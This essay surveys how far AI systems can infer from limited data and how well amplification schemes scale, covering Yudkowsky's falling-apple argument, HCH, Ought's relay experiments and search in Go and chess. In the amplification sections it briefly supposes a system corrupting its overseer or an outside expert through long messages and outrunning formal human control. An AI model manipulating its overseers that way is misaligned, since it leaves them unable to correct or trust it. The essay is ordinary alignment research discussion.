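Most disagreement about these limits is over how soon they take effect. In Yudkowsky's story, stars across the galaxy brighten and dim, one per second, for about a month and a half, sending 4,194,304 bits to an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The bits form a picture of a scene in a five-dimensional universe, and another picture arrives ten years later. Scientists work out the physics of that universe from a handful of these pictures and, much later, enough about the senders' psychology to deceive them.

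Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the evidence available to him. He wrote that a superintelligence that reasoned perfectly from evidence and watched a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. It might guess the theory from the first frame if that frame also showed a bent blade of grass.

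Counting bits supports Yudkowsky's argument. Suppose a theory of physics, together with a description of the scene, takes 10,000 bits to write down. There are at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ theories of that length, so 10,000 well-chosen bits would be enough to pick one. Three colour frames of 640 by 480 pixels contain about 22 million bits. But Yudkowsky also accepts that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit uncorrelated with a quantity carries no information about it. His argument therefore rests on how many of the 22 million bits depend on which theory of gravity is true.

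Very few do, according to *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a reply by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal. Two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. If nothing else acted on them, each would move about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, the width of a dozen or so atoms. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of a mistake in converting force to acceleration, which does not affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple about seven billion times as hard.

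More footage and more computation would help up to a point. If each frame located an apple to within a tenth of a millimetre, and the errors were independent, averaging ten billion frames would locate it to within about a nanometre. A camera taking 30 frames a second would need more than ten years to record them. But errors caused by wind are not independent. As titotal points out, two apples side by side can alter the airflow so that it draws them slightly together, and no amount of averaging would separate this from gravity. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in 1798, but he had to build an apparatus that kept out draughts and vibration.

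The webcam shows apples accelerating downwards, but many theories predict that. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert a constant force, or objects might carry some unseen property like electric charge. If the apples fall because masses attract each other, there must be a body outside the picture about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in it. The video also can't show how that attraction changes with distance, because the differences are too small for a webcam to record. Over a two-metre fall, an apple would get about 0.2 micrometres further under the real inverse-square law than if gravity stayed as strong as it was at the start, and about 0.3 micrometres further under an inverse-cube law.

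When two theories predict the same frames, seeing those frames doesn't change their relative odds, so a theory that was a thousand times less likely than the other before the video is still a thousand times less likely afterwards. The choice then depends on how plausible each theory was to begin with. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner judges this by simplicity, treating a theory as half as likely for every extra bit needed to state it. One reader of titotal's essay replied that Einstein's equations are short for someone who knows the mathematics of curved space, so general relativity need not start far behind Newton's theory. That may be true, but a constant downward acceleration is shorter to state than either theory and fits the apple's fall just as well.

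The pictures in titotal's essay are also an example of this. The apple and the grass were both computer graphics, drawn by programs that contain neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A system that inferred either theory from those pictures would have been wrong about the world they came from.

titotal rebuts a stronger claim than Yudkowsky wrote, taking "under consideration" to mean a theory that the system has deduced and could act on. The essay concedes that there are other readings. If Yudkowsky meant only that a superintelligence would think of general relativity, the claim is much more plausible, since that takes mathematics, and Riemann had worked out the geometry before Einstein needed it. To give the theory good odds against Newton's, the system would need particular observations, such as those of Mercury's orbit, which turns about 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree)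 more per century than Newton's theory predicts.

*Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* cites programs that recovered physical laws from records of moving objects. Yudkowsky commented that this did not support his claim, and called it "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo". Another commenter pointed out how much someone must already have understood to reduce raw video to a few variables.

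### Known laws and an uncertain start

A system can know the laws of physics exactly and still lack the data to predict what will happen. AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* (2023) considers a ball that bounces without friction between three discs, each 2 centimetres in radius and at least 5 centimetres from the others. If the player is unsure of the ball's path by a small distance *d*, the two extreme paths hit the curved edge of a disc at slightly different angles and leave in directions that differ by at least 2*d*/(2 cm) radians. By the time they have travelled 5 centimetres to the next disc, they are at least 5*d* apart. An uncertainty the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, therefore grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, and the player can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disc.

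With each bounce, the player loses about 2.3 bits of information about the ball's position. A camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre allows useful predictions for three bounces, and one a thousand times more accurate allows seven. To predict 24 bounces, the player would need to know the starting position to within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ metres, a distance thousands of times smaller than a proton. Faster computers do not improve any of these figures.

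*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that arguments of this kind would also rule out successful human planning. Chaos limits people too, yet they plan successfully by relying on the regular parts of the world. To show that no system could do much better, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all of that regularity. Acting on a chaotic system can also make it predictable. Rapid vibration, for example, can hold a double pendulum upright. AI Impacts makes a similar observation about pinball, where skilled players catch the ball on the flippers and send it up ramps with predictable paths.

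Both sides have a point, because chaos can make a problem require more computation or more data. In the reply, hard sudoku puzzles count as chaotic systems. A sudoku solver has the exact starting position, so the only difficulty is computation. A pinball player has to measure the starting position, and that measurement stops being useful for prediction after a few bounces. But she can look again after each bounce and recover the 2.3 bits she has just lost. So chaos is a strong argument against predicting everything in advance from one set of observations, but not against acting well while new observations keep arriving.

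### Exchanging computation for data

Computation can replace an experiment when the result follows, by a manageable calculation, from laws and starting conditions that the system already has. An engineer who knows the strength of steel and the loads on a bridge can calculate whether the bridge will hold before anyone builds it, though she still relies on earlier tests of steel. Where nobody knows the law or has measured the starting conditions, a simulation only reflects its designer's assumptions.

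Knowing the physical laws is not enough when the calculation is too large. An exact quantum simulation of 50 particles, each with two possible states, must store 2⁵⁰ numbers, which take up about 18 million gigabytes, and each additional particle doubles this. Good approximations often make the full calculation unnecessary. When they fail, preparing the material and measuring it is easier. The participant who thought HCH lacked enough evidence also argued that getting more evidence often takes far less computation than working out the answer.

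The cipher shows how much computation outside information can save. Each revealed digit of the key halves the number of keys left to try. With all 128 digits unknown, the machine that tries 10¹⁸ keys a second needs about ten trillion years. If someone reveals 88 digits, about a trillion keys remain, and the same machine tries them all in about a millionth of a second. For the random function, however, no amount of computation can replace even one reply.

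The same search can also require computation in one case and outside data in another. Suppose the test for the marked item among 1,000,000 is a program that the system can run, such as checking whether one number divides another. The 500,000 tests are then computation, and a larger computer finishes them sooner. If the tests require a laboratory, each one has to get its result from the outside world. Whether a core needs outside information therefore often depends on whether it can check its own guesses.

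### One day with a person

Christiano applied his obstruction to human values. A system that can interact with a person for only a day may be unable to work out what she values, however clever it is. She may not yet know the answers to its questions, and her first reaction to a question may differ from what she would think after a year. She might first need a long time to reflect, or someone might need to study her brain. The number of bits is unlikely to be the problem, since answering a yes-or-no question every 30 seconds for eight hours would give 960 answers, enough to distinguish among 2⁹⁶⁰ possible sets of values.

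Christiano granted that this might prevent amplification from ever reaching policies that understand people better than a day's contact allows, but he did not think it was an important obstruction. A very good policy could be based on a few simple facts, with almost no understanding of human values. People don't want anything terrible to happen, they want to stay in control of the systems they build, and they don't want those systems to lose out to competitors. A system that acted on these facts could remain under human control, keep its influence, and learn the details of human values later by interacting with people. At worst, he thought, it would have to be especially cautious or risk doing some terrible things in the short term, which he did not consider catastrophic.

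One reader objected that failing to understand what people consider terrible is exactly how things go wrong in Yudkowsky's stories about wishes and genies. The reader added that because computers think faster than people, formal control over the system might not matter enough. The objection is strongest when the system acts quickly and a mistake is hard to undo, because Christiano's answer assumes there will be time to ask. Christiano also concedes that the information must eventually come from people, so his plan only postpones the query to the world. This fits his statement two years later that a core would probably have to make such queries.

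The random function might encode things other than values. If its replies are just random bits, losing them does no harm, because another set would be equally good. In Christiano's view, the worst case is that they contain information about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions. A policy without that information might then lose to one that has it, and waiting would not help, because the competitor benefits in the meantime. Some human skill may depend on information of this kind, if Dai was right that a person can use the skill only when she sees the whole task.

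## Experiments with people who each see one piece of a problem

Experiments with people can test whether a hard task can be solved in pieces. Ought, a nonprofit research group, used the term factored cognition for the idea that many small contributions might add up to a solution, even if the workers mostly don't know what the whole problem is. Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts with a person who has 15 minutes and a computer. She can look up facts and do calculations, but she can't learn enough physics to describe a field theory with spontaneously broken supersymmetry. If she can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of herself, who each have 15 minutes and whose answers reach her instantly, that single amplification adds up to 25 hours of work. If every copy has 100 assistants of her own, the total can pass 2,500 hours.

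The many hours may be the wrong kind. Dai's doubt was about tacit knowledge, which a person can use only by doing the whole task and cannot state in parts.

### A sentence that nobody reads whole

Someone who has learned French from thousands of examples can't recite the rules she follows. She can use what she knows only by reading a sentence and letting a translation come to her. If a system cuts the sentence up so that no translator sees all of it, she can't use this knowledge and the translation gets worse.

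Christiano accepted this loss. He wrote that after enough rounds, the system might know no French and could only recommend a dictionary. He used the term "impoverished overseer" for the person at the bottom of the system, who answers only the billion most common questions. The system would have to relearn everything else from outside sources and store it, which is one reason he expected a core to seek information from the world.

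Dai replied in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that learning from outsiders has the same problem. If the system sends an outside expert long messages, it may corrupt her, as it might have corrupted the overseer, and then learn from her corrupted answers. If it sends her fragments, she can't apply her tacit knowledge either, and the system won't get all the information it needs.

The rejoinder is strong for knowledge that someone has to draw out by asking, such as what a particular user would object to. It is weaker for translation, because translators have already published millions of sentences alongside their translations. Each pair reflects a translator's tacit knowledge, and a system can use it without anyone explaining that knowledge. The remaining question is whether the copies add anything to such data. Dai knew of only one way for them to match a machine translator trained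 on sentence pairs. The person would act as a "human transistor", working through the network's arithmetic by hand and ignoring everything she knew about either language.

Christiano thought a less drastic method would work. The copies would first turn the source text into a representation of its meaning, then turn that representation into the other language. To find what a phrase means, a copy would ask whether it is an idiom, how its meaning depends on its parts, which sentences in a database use similar constructions, and whether a proposed meaning fits those uses.

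Dai asked Christiano to apply this procedure to a 20-word sentence that begins "Some of the undisciplined children in his class couldn't sit still" and gives their limit as a few seconds. The procedure is to try every way of splitting the sentence in two, find the likely meanings of each half, and then judge how plausible each combination is. The halves are split in the same way, down to single words. Answering every question afresh would take 3¹⁹, or about 1.2 billion, questions about phrases. Storing the answers reduces this to 210, one for each run of consecutive words. But each of those leads to further questions about plausibility, and Christiano said that working through the whole tree would be exponentially slow.

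Dai had chosen the sentence because it is subtly ambiguous: it can mean that some of the undisciplined children couldn't sit still, or that such children tended to be unable to. Christiano thought the system would have to go much deeper to find the second reading. He wasn't sure it could find it without searching a very large body of text or working systematically through nearby meanings. The search would bring in data, and working through nearby meanings would take more calls.

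Dai raised another problem. A learned model can translate well without knowing any linguistics, but this method needs copies that can analyse grammar and meaning explicitly, which may be harder to learn than translation itself. Christiano agreed that, in iterated amplification generally, the sub-tasks can't be much harder to learn than the task. If linguists are wrong about some concept, all the copies that learned it from them will share the mistake.

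Christiano's confidence came largely from a game in which someone names a task that seems hard to split and he proposes a way to split it. He found it very hard to get stuck. But the game tests only whether the next split looks reasonable. Nobody carries out the billions of steps below that split or checks the resulting translation.

### Ten minutes each

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes two simple ways to give a person more help than one sitting allows, iteration and recursion. In iteration, workers take turns, and each receives the problem together with the previous worker's partial answer. In recursion, as in HCH, a worker asks others sub-questions. To compute 351 × 5,019, she might ask for 300 × 5,019, then 50 × 5,019, and then the sum of those two answers and 5,019, which is 1,761,669.

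Recursion is awkward with real people, because a worker who asks a sub-question must wait for the answer. If her clock stops while she waits, she gets extra time to think. Ought preferred to pass her half-finished page to someone else when the answer arrived. Anything she knew but hadn't written down is then lost, which can happen even with an arithmetic problem.

Ought tried iteration first. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a short program. Buck Shlegeris proposed the idea. Ben Goldhaber led the project and reported the results with Owain Evans in *Solving math problems by relay*. The first player saw only the problem and had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. The next player took over the document and the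 editor. A relay ended when someone computed the correct answer, which the website could confirm.

One of the simpler problems asks in how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The number of ways to write *n* using no number larger than *k* is the number of ways using none larger than *k* − 1, plus the number of ways to write *n* − *k* using none larger than *k*. A program can fill in a table of at most 10,000 entries, adding two earlier entries each time, to get the answer, 190,569,291. The problem suits the format because once a player has written this rule down, her successor can program it without knowing how it was derived.

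The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four, in 48 hours of work altogether. Some of the relays went as follows.

| Problem | Relay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | three attempts | players quickly built on one another's work and solved it |
| Empty Chairs | seven people | unsolved, with substantial progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 attempts | off by 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 people | unsolved, because of an error in one line of code |

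Goldhaber and Evans expected one of their players, working alone, to need 20 to 90 minutes for such a problem. The 48 hours amount to 288 turns, or about seven turns (72 minutes) per problem. Fifteen of the 40 relays had five players or fewer, so they stopped within 50 minutes, before one person would have finished the harder problems. Four successes in 40 relays are therefore weak evidence of what relays could do with more turns. Even the longest relay had only 41 turns, and the whole experiment used fewer core calls than a two-level tree in which each person has 20 assistants.

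Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient than working alone on these problems. They had made no rigorous comparison, and they thought players might improve as they learned to split problems and coordinate. Goldhaber later wrote that he didn't think much could be concluded about the larger question, because he couldn't tell whether the difficulty lay in the problems, the teams or the software. The players were also different people, unlike the copies in Christiano's proposal, so they couldn't read each other's notes with the knowledge a person has of her own habits.

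A proper comparison would not have needed many more people. Suppose soloists solve 70% of problems in 90 minutes and relays solve 40% in the same total time. An experimenter would need about 42 attempts of each kind, or at most 126 hours of work, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The experiment would still compare only beginners, on puzzles that take about an hour.

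### What the players ran out of

The 41-person relay is the best evidence that more turns don't always help. A step number is one whose neighbouring digits differ by one, such as 45656. The problem was to count very long step numbers that contain all ten digits. The players' program marked each digit true or false depending on whether a number already contained it, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as absent. The error reached the last player, after nearly seven hours of work, because finding it required understanding both the problem and the code, and each player's ten minutes was too short for that.

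A small test might have exposed the error. Exactly one ten-digit number qualifies, 9876543210, and the faulty program would have missed it because the 9 appears only at the start. A player who ran the program on ten-digit numbers would have got zero instead of one, without needing to read the code. But someone had to think of the test and leave it as an instruction. Ought's taxonomy had already described this difficulty in trees of workers. Every worker may do her own part sensibly while the whole goes wrong, and a system of short-sighted workers may need to be good at reasoning about large computations before it can check its own.

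A participant in the relay described the same shortage of time. On some problems, it took the full ten minutes to read a ten-page document of earlier players' attempts, which left no clear next step. The participant made progress when someone had left a self-contained job. For example, one problem about primes needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and the participant could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

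If every player spends *r* minutes of a ten-minute turn reading the notes and the rest on useful work, a relay takes 10/(10 − *r*) times as long as a person who needs no notes. With five minutes of reading it takes twice as long, and with eight minutes five times. With ten minutes it never finishes, however many players join. When reading takes up most of the turn, a longer turn reduces the slowdown sharply. If the notes take nine minutes to read, going from ten-minute to 20-minute turns cuts the slowdown from tenfold to less than twofold. The length of a single core call therefore matters more here than step size, and repeated amplification can't make up for a short call unless workers learn to limit how much each of them must read.

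Players tried to keep the document organised by labelling notes so that later players could see what to skip, striking out dead ends, and spending whole turns tidying up. One reader suggested instructing one player in every few to do nothing but organise the document, and the participant recalled that at least one group had come up with this plan itself.

Goldhaber and Evans cite a related study in which chains of people improved a tool without understanding why it worked, with each person able to pass only limited information to the next. Passing on a theory of how the tool worked could make the next person do worse, and the researchers suspected that a theory made people stop experimenting too early. Each person in that study could try the tool, just as the relay's programmers could run their code and use a website that confirmed correct answers. Both chains could learn from trials what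 no earlier member had written down, which people who only exchange messages cannot do.

In 2019 Ought moved to tree-shaped experiments with its own software, Mosaic, in which each participant saw only one sub-question. It also switched from having people split questions to having them judge experts' answers piece by piece. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (January 2020) reports experiments of this kind on arguments about movie reviews. Dai's objection applies less to judging answers than to producing them, since an expert who sees the whole task can use her tacit knowledge, and the judges only have to check what she says. But a justification that rests on tacit knowledge may be just as hard to split into checkable steps. By 2022 Ought was publishing tools for combining calls to language models.

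### Ramanujan's continued fraction

The objection from tacit knowledge is hardest to answer for discoveries, because nobody can say in advance which steps would lead to them. Alex Zhu raised it in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, using the example of the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced nearly 3,900 results, often by what seemed to be sudden insight.

A friend gave Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to *n*. The numbers to the left of house *x* have the same sum as the numbers to its right, and *n* is between 50 and 500. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction that solves the problem for every such street. When asked how he did it, he said that he knew at once the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and the answer came to mind.

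Each step of a solution is easy to write out afterwards. The two sums are equal exactly when *x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2, and multiplying by 8 and adding 1 turns this into

(2*n* + 1)² − 2(2*x*)² = 1.

So (2*n* + 1)/(2*x*) must be very close to the square root of 2. That root can be written as 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)), and cutting the expression off at successive points gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on. Every second fraction, starting from 3/2, gives a solution. For example, 17/12 gives house 6 on a street of 8 houses, and 577/408 gives house 204 on a street of 288, the only solution in the range.

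A group of people who each have ten minutes could also find 288 by dividing up the 451 possible lengths and testing each. They could check every line of the argument above. It is less clear whether any of them would think of continued fractions without a library. With one, they could look up the connection instead of discovering it, because Lagrange had connected equations of this form with continued fractions in the eighteenth century. This would not have worked for Ramanujan's new results, because no book contained the connection.

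Zhu made the same distinction between verifying ideas and producing them. Mathematicians have confirmed nearly all of Ramanujan's claims, so explicit reasoning can verify them. But Zhu saw no reason to think that explicit reasoning could reproduce the intuitions behind them, and he noted that no mathematician since had reasoned as Ramanujan did. If HCH is universal in Christiano's sense, it should do at least as well as a theorem-proving program that thinks like Ramanujan.

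One commenter guessed that HCH would have to take such a program apart, work out why it succeeds and then reason in the same way. This might be possible, but the commenter doubted that it would be efficient, since understanding an opaque algorithm could take far more computation than running it. Another suggested the weaker requirement that HCH label as problematic any computation it can't understand within a fixed multiple of the computation's own length. That would keep the system from trusting reasoning it doesn't follow, but it would lose some of the best results.

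A reply quoted from *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan* disputes the premise, on the grounds that Ramanujan's mind was not wholly unlike those of other brilliant mathematicians, so a system that can imitate today's Fields medallists should be able to imitate him. This may be right, but then the insight comes from the core. A core that imitates a Fields medallist for a whole working life already has the ability in question, while one that imitates her for only ten minutes has the same problem as the relay.

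In the 2018 discussion, Zhu had given a more everyday example of an awkward friend who takes clever replies on slips of paper to his dates and reads from them when he gets stuck. It is easy to tell him to stop, but very hard to explain what is wrong with the slips in a way that keeps him from making a different mistake next time. Christiano answered that such cases show that people have a great deal of implicit knowledge, but not that an AI must share it to be safe. His answer defends the safety of a system without this knowledge, but doesn't address how much less it could do.

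### Wentworth's criticism

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that experience with human organisations already counts against solving problems by splitting them. A hundred people can always do in a month what one of them can, if the other 99 stand aside, though in practice groups may not think of this. Wentworth rejected this as a defence of splitting problems, because amplification needs the hundred to succeed when nobody does a large part of the work.

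He granted that work divides well on production lines and in competitive markets for interchangeable goods, and he was more hopeful about mathematics than about anything involving the real world. But a scheme that relies on splitting problems has to split each sub-problem in turn, and a single one that people can't split may spoil the result.

The damage depends on the size of the pieces. A sub-problem that nobody can split does no harm if one person can solve it in the time allowed. If 15 minutes is too short, a day may be enough, although examples of a day's work cost much more to collect for training. A system could also ask an outside expert about an unsplittable piece and use her answer as data. Wentworth's argument holds against designs that allow only a short time and forbid such queries, and Christiano had already expected to need the queries.

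One reader asked why the troubles of human institutions should carry over to HCH. Wentworth replied that its parts imitate people, since HCH is meant to do more than one person can while training only on imitation of people. Some of those troubles would probably shrink, because copies of one person don't compete for promotion and don't need to be recruited. But the relay's volunteers also had no evident reason to mislead one another, and they still lost hours to unreadable notes and a bug that nobody had time to find.

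Another commenter thought people could trade real-world examples for and against splitting problems endlessly, and wanted to discuss how researchers should change their minds as results come in. Wentworth answered that existing examples provide far more evidence. There are more of them, but a company rarely gives the same problem to both a divided team and one person with equal time, so we can't tell from its record how much splitting the work hurt and how much the problem was just hard.

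## Experiments with board games, where the rules supply all the information

Unlike company records, board games let a researcher test the same player on the same problem with different amounts of computation. She can have one trained network choose each move with a single call, then with 400 or 100,000 calls, and compare how well it plays.

The rules of a board game determine which moves are legal, which position each move leads to and who has won at the end, so a program that has them can explore any line of play without asking a person or running an experiment. Each legal move also gives the program one sub-question, so nobody has to work out how to split the problem. If the program plays better with more calls to its fixed core, the improvement comes from the extra computation.

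### How a search amplifies a network

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described the standard method in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), the paper on AlphaGo Zero. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and a value, which estimates who will win. The search then runs many simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. There it calls the network once and uses the value to update its estimate of every move along the path. At each position it follows the move with the highest score

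Q + *c* · P · √N / (1 + *n*),

where Q is the average value found so far after that move, P is the network's probability for it, *n* is the number of earlier visits to the move, N is the number of visits to the position, and *c* is a constant.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) sets *c* to 1.5. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2. After 100 simulations, A has 80 visits and an average value of 0, and B has 20 visits and an average of 0.2, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A now scores about 0.15 and B about 0.34, so the next simulation goes to B. If B keeps its lead, most of the later visits go to a move that the network alone would not have chosen.

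Each simulation calls the core once, unless it reaches a finished game, which the rules score. The number of simulations per move is therefore the step size. For distillation, the program records the share of visits each move received and trains the network to output those shares as its move probabilities in one call. It also trains the network's value estimate to predict the winner. The new network then guides the next searches. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, calls this loop an "amplification process". Here a fixed program directs the calls, whereas a person does so in Christiano's proposal.

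AlphaGo Zero started from a network with random weights and used 1,600 simulations per move in training, which took about 0.4 seconds. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on games between people. That network predicted experts' moves better and was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in strength within a day. So in Go, a core that started with no ability could reach this level through many rounds, with no outside information beyond the rules.

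The commenter in the 2018 exchange had said that one amplification with unlimited computation should be enough. In *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for problems with a single decision-maker. They define the optimal improvement as the best policy attainable in one update. If the update is unrestricted, the best one solves the whole problem. If it may change the policy only in certain positions, the best one solves a smaller problem made up of those positions, with the old policy acting everywhere else. In practice, the unrestricted update takes too much computation on large problems. In Hex, for example, two players fill a board and try to connect opposite sides. A program can search every order of filling a 3 by 3 board, because there are at most 362,880, but a 9 by 9 board has about 6 × 10¹²⁰.

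### One call against many

After 40 days of training a larger network, Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero with and without search. They used Elo ratings, in which a player with a 200-point lead is expected to win about 75% of games. The network alone, playing its most probable move, reached 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, it reached 5,185. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

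A single network call could still play strongly. AlphaGo Fan, the search program that beat the European champion in 2015, rated 3,144 in the same comparison while running on 176 graphics processors. Two years later, one call to a better network came within 89 points of that rating.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) made similar comparisons in chess. They tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero using the policy network alone, the value network alone, and a search of 400 simulations. AlphaZero is DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on the same principles. Using the value network alone takes one call for each legal move, or roughly 30 per position.

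| Calls per move | AlphaZero | Leela Chess Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (policy only) | 1,777 | 2,292 |
| about 30 (value of each legal move) | 1,992 | 2,418 |
| 400 (tree search) | 2,470 | 2,858 |

Search added 693 points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's, which was the stronger of the two. A better core needs less help from search, but AlphaZero's network called 400 times still beat Leela's called once by 178 points.

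Braun measured a much wider range of step sizes. His chess network has 6.32 million parameters and learned from 3.25 million games against itself in 2.5 days, on a machine that cost $43.20 to rent. He rated it against Stockfish 13, a conventional chess engine that he limited to a fixed number of positions per move.

| Simulations per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1,658 | |
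| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The last tenfold increase in search still helped, adding 137 points, enough to score about 69% against the version with a tenth of the search. But it used 90,000 extra calls per move to gain about a sixth of what the first 100 calls had gained. Each rating is based on 100 games and is uncertain by about 50 points, so the flattening of the curve is more certain than its exact shape.

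The two largest searches also ran several simulations at once, which weakens a search a little because a simulation cannot use the results of others that are still running. In a separate test with 1,000 simulations per move, running 16 at a time made the matches about 11 times faster and lowered the rating by 45 points, a difference within the margin of error. With only 100 simulations per move, it lowered the rating by about 235 points. Simulations that build on one another help more than the same number run in parallel, especially when there are few.

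### Strong players that do not search

The largest chess transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained has 270 million parameters and does no tree search. It evaluates each legal move once and plays the best. Its rating in their tournament was 2,299, which is 307 points above AlphaZero's value network used in the same way and 171 below AlphaZero with 400 search simulations. The transformer solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, nearly matching AlphaZero with search (95.6%). Memorization cannot explain the puzzle result, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the transformer's training data.

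But Stockfish 16 had done the computation before the game, by producing the 15.3 billion move evaluations that the transformer learned from. At 50 milliseconds each, these would take one processor 8,864 days. Stockfish was rated 2,711 with the same 50 milliseconds per move, so distillation lost 412 points even with a very large model.

In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) got stronger play from each call by designing the network around the geometry of the board. Their 243-million-parameter model reached a rating of 2,347 with one call per move, using about a thirtieth of the computation of the 270-million-parameter transformer. It learned from 500 million games in which an earlier transformer had searched 600 positions per move. At about 200 positions per game, generating this data took up to 6 × 10¹³ calls.

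In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested single calls to Leela's BT4 network, without search, on puzzles in which one side can force checkmate. The network's accuracy fell steadily as the solution got longer.

| Moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one call | 99.6% | 97.0% | 89.0% | 77.6% | 70.7% |

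BT4 also won all five games against a player rated above 2,100, though five games are too few to measure its strength precisely. Lin and colleagues found a position in which BT4 could give checkmate at once but gave the mating move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. They traced the mistake partly to the weight the network gave to one of its own pawns. When they removed that pawn, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. A search would have corrected the mistake almost immediately, because the first simulation to try the mating move would have reached a finished game.

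The decline with puzzle length fits the theory that long chains of dependent steps are hard for a network of fixed depth. But longer puzzles may also be harder in other ways, which weakens this evidence.

### Why ratings from different pools do not compare

These ratings cannot be compared with ratings from other tables. Elo measures only differences between players, so adding 500 points to everyone in a pool would change no prediction. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero point, and they choose different ones. Ruoss and colleagues tied their tournament scale to the transformer's rating of 2,299 against other programs on Lichess, an online chess site. Against people on Lichess, the same transformer rated 2,895. The 596-point difference comes entirely from the change of opponents.

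Leela's rating varies just as much. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) gives it as 3,444 on the Computer Chess Rating Lists in April 2026, compared with 2,858 for Leela with 400 simulations in the DeepMind tournament. The versions and thinking times also differ, so part of the gap may be a real difference in strength, but these ratings aren't enough to tell how much. Copying ratings from one paper to another can also introduce errors. Monroe and Chalmers give AlphaZero's policy a rating of 1,620, which they took from Ruoss and colleagues. The current text of that paper has 1,777, although both papers give the big transformer 2,299.

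So we can't conclude from Braun's rating of 3,251 that his small network with 100,000 simulations is stronger than Leela with 400. Comparing ratings within one table is safer, but the differences still depend on who played whom, because Elo assumes that strength is a single quantity. Jones points out that in rock-paper-scissors, ratings don't help predict who will win.

### What extra calls cannot make up for

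A small core can replace a large one, but it needs many more calls. Braun distilled his finished player into a network of about 470,000 parameters, 13.4 times smaller, by training it on 20 million stored positions. This student rated 2,697 with 10,000 simulations per move and 2,873 with 100,000. The full network rated 2,925 with only 1,000, so the student did not clearly match it even with a hundred times as many calls. Each student call takes less compute, but if compute is proportional to the number of parameters, 100,000 of them take about as much as 7,500 calls to the full network.

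In an earlier pair of networks, the student trailed its teacher by 176 points when both used 25 simulations and by 258 points when both used 250. According to Braun, the gap grew because search amplifies the better network's advantage in choosing where to look, instead of averaging out the weaker one's errors. With unlimited search both would play perfectly, but with any practical amount of search the quality of the core matters a great deal.

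Monroe and Chalmers describe an extreme case from a tournament game, in which Leela held a seemingly lost position by building a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the opponent can't break through. Their largest network gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% in a single call and evaluated the position as a draw. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated it as an easy win for Leela's opponent, and its evaluation stayed roughly the same for over 100 moves. This is one position, chosen because it is striking, but it shows that a search can repeat a mistaken evaluation billions of times when the moves that would correct it are too far ahead to reach.

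### Exchanging training for play

Computation can be spent on training, which improves every later use of the model, or on searching during play. Jones measured the trade-off between them in the board game Hex. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 and saved about 2,800 snapshots of them during training. Another program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards of this size, so he could set perfect play at zero and measure how far each model fell short.

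While a model was still improving, ten times as much training computation added about 500 points. A player with twice its opponent's computation won about two games in three. Christiano suggested a simple model with the same result, in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computation and the highest number wins. Each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven, or by about 120,000 from the smallest board to the largest. The growth was smooth, with no sudden jump that would suggest a key insight. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

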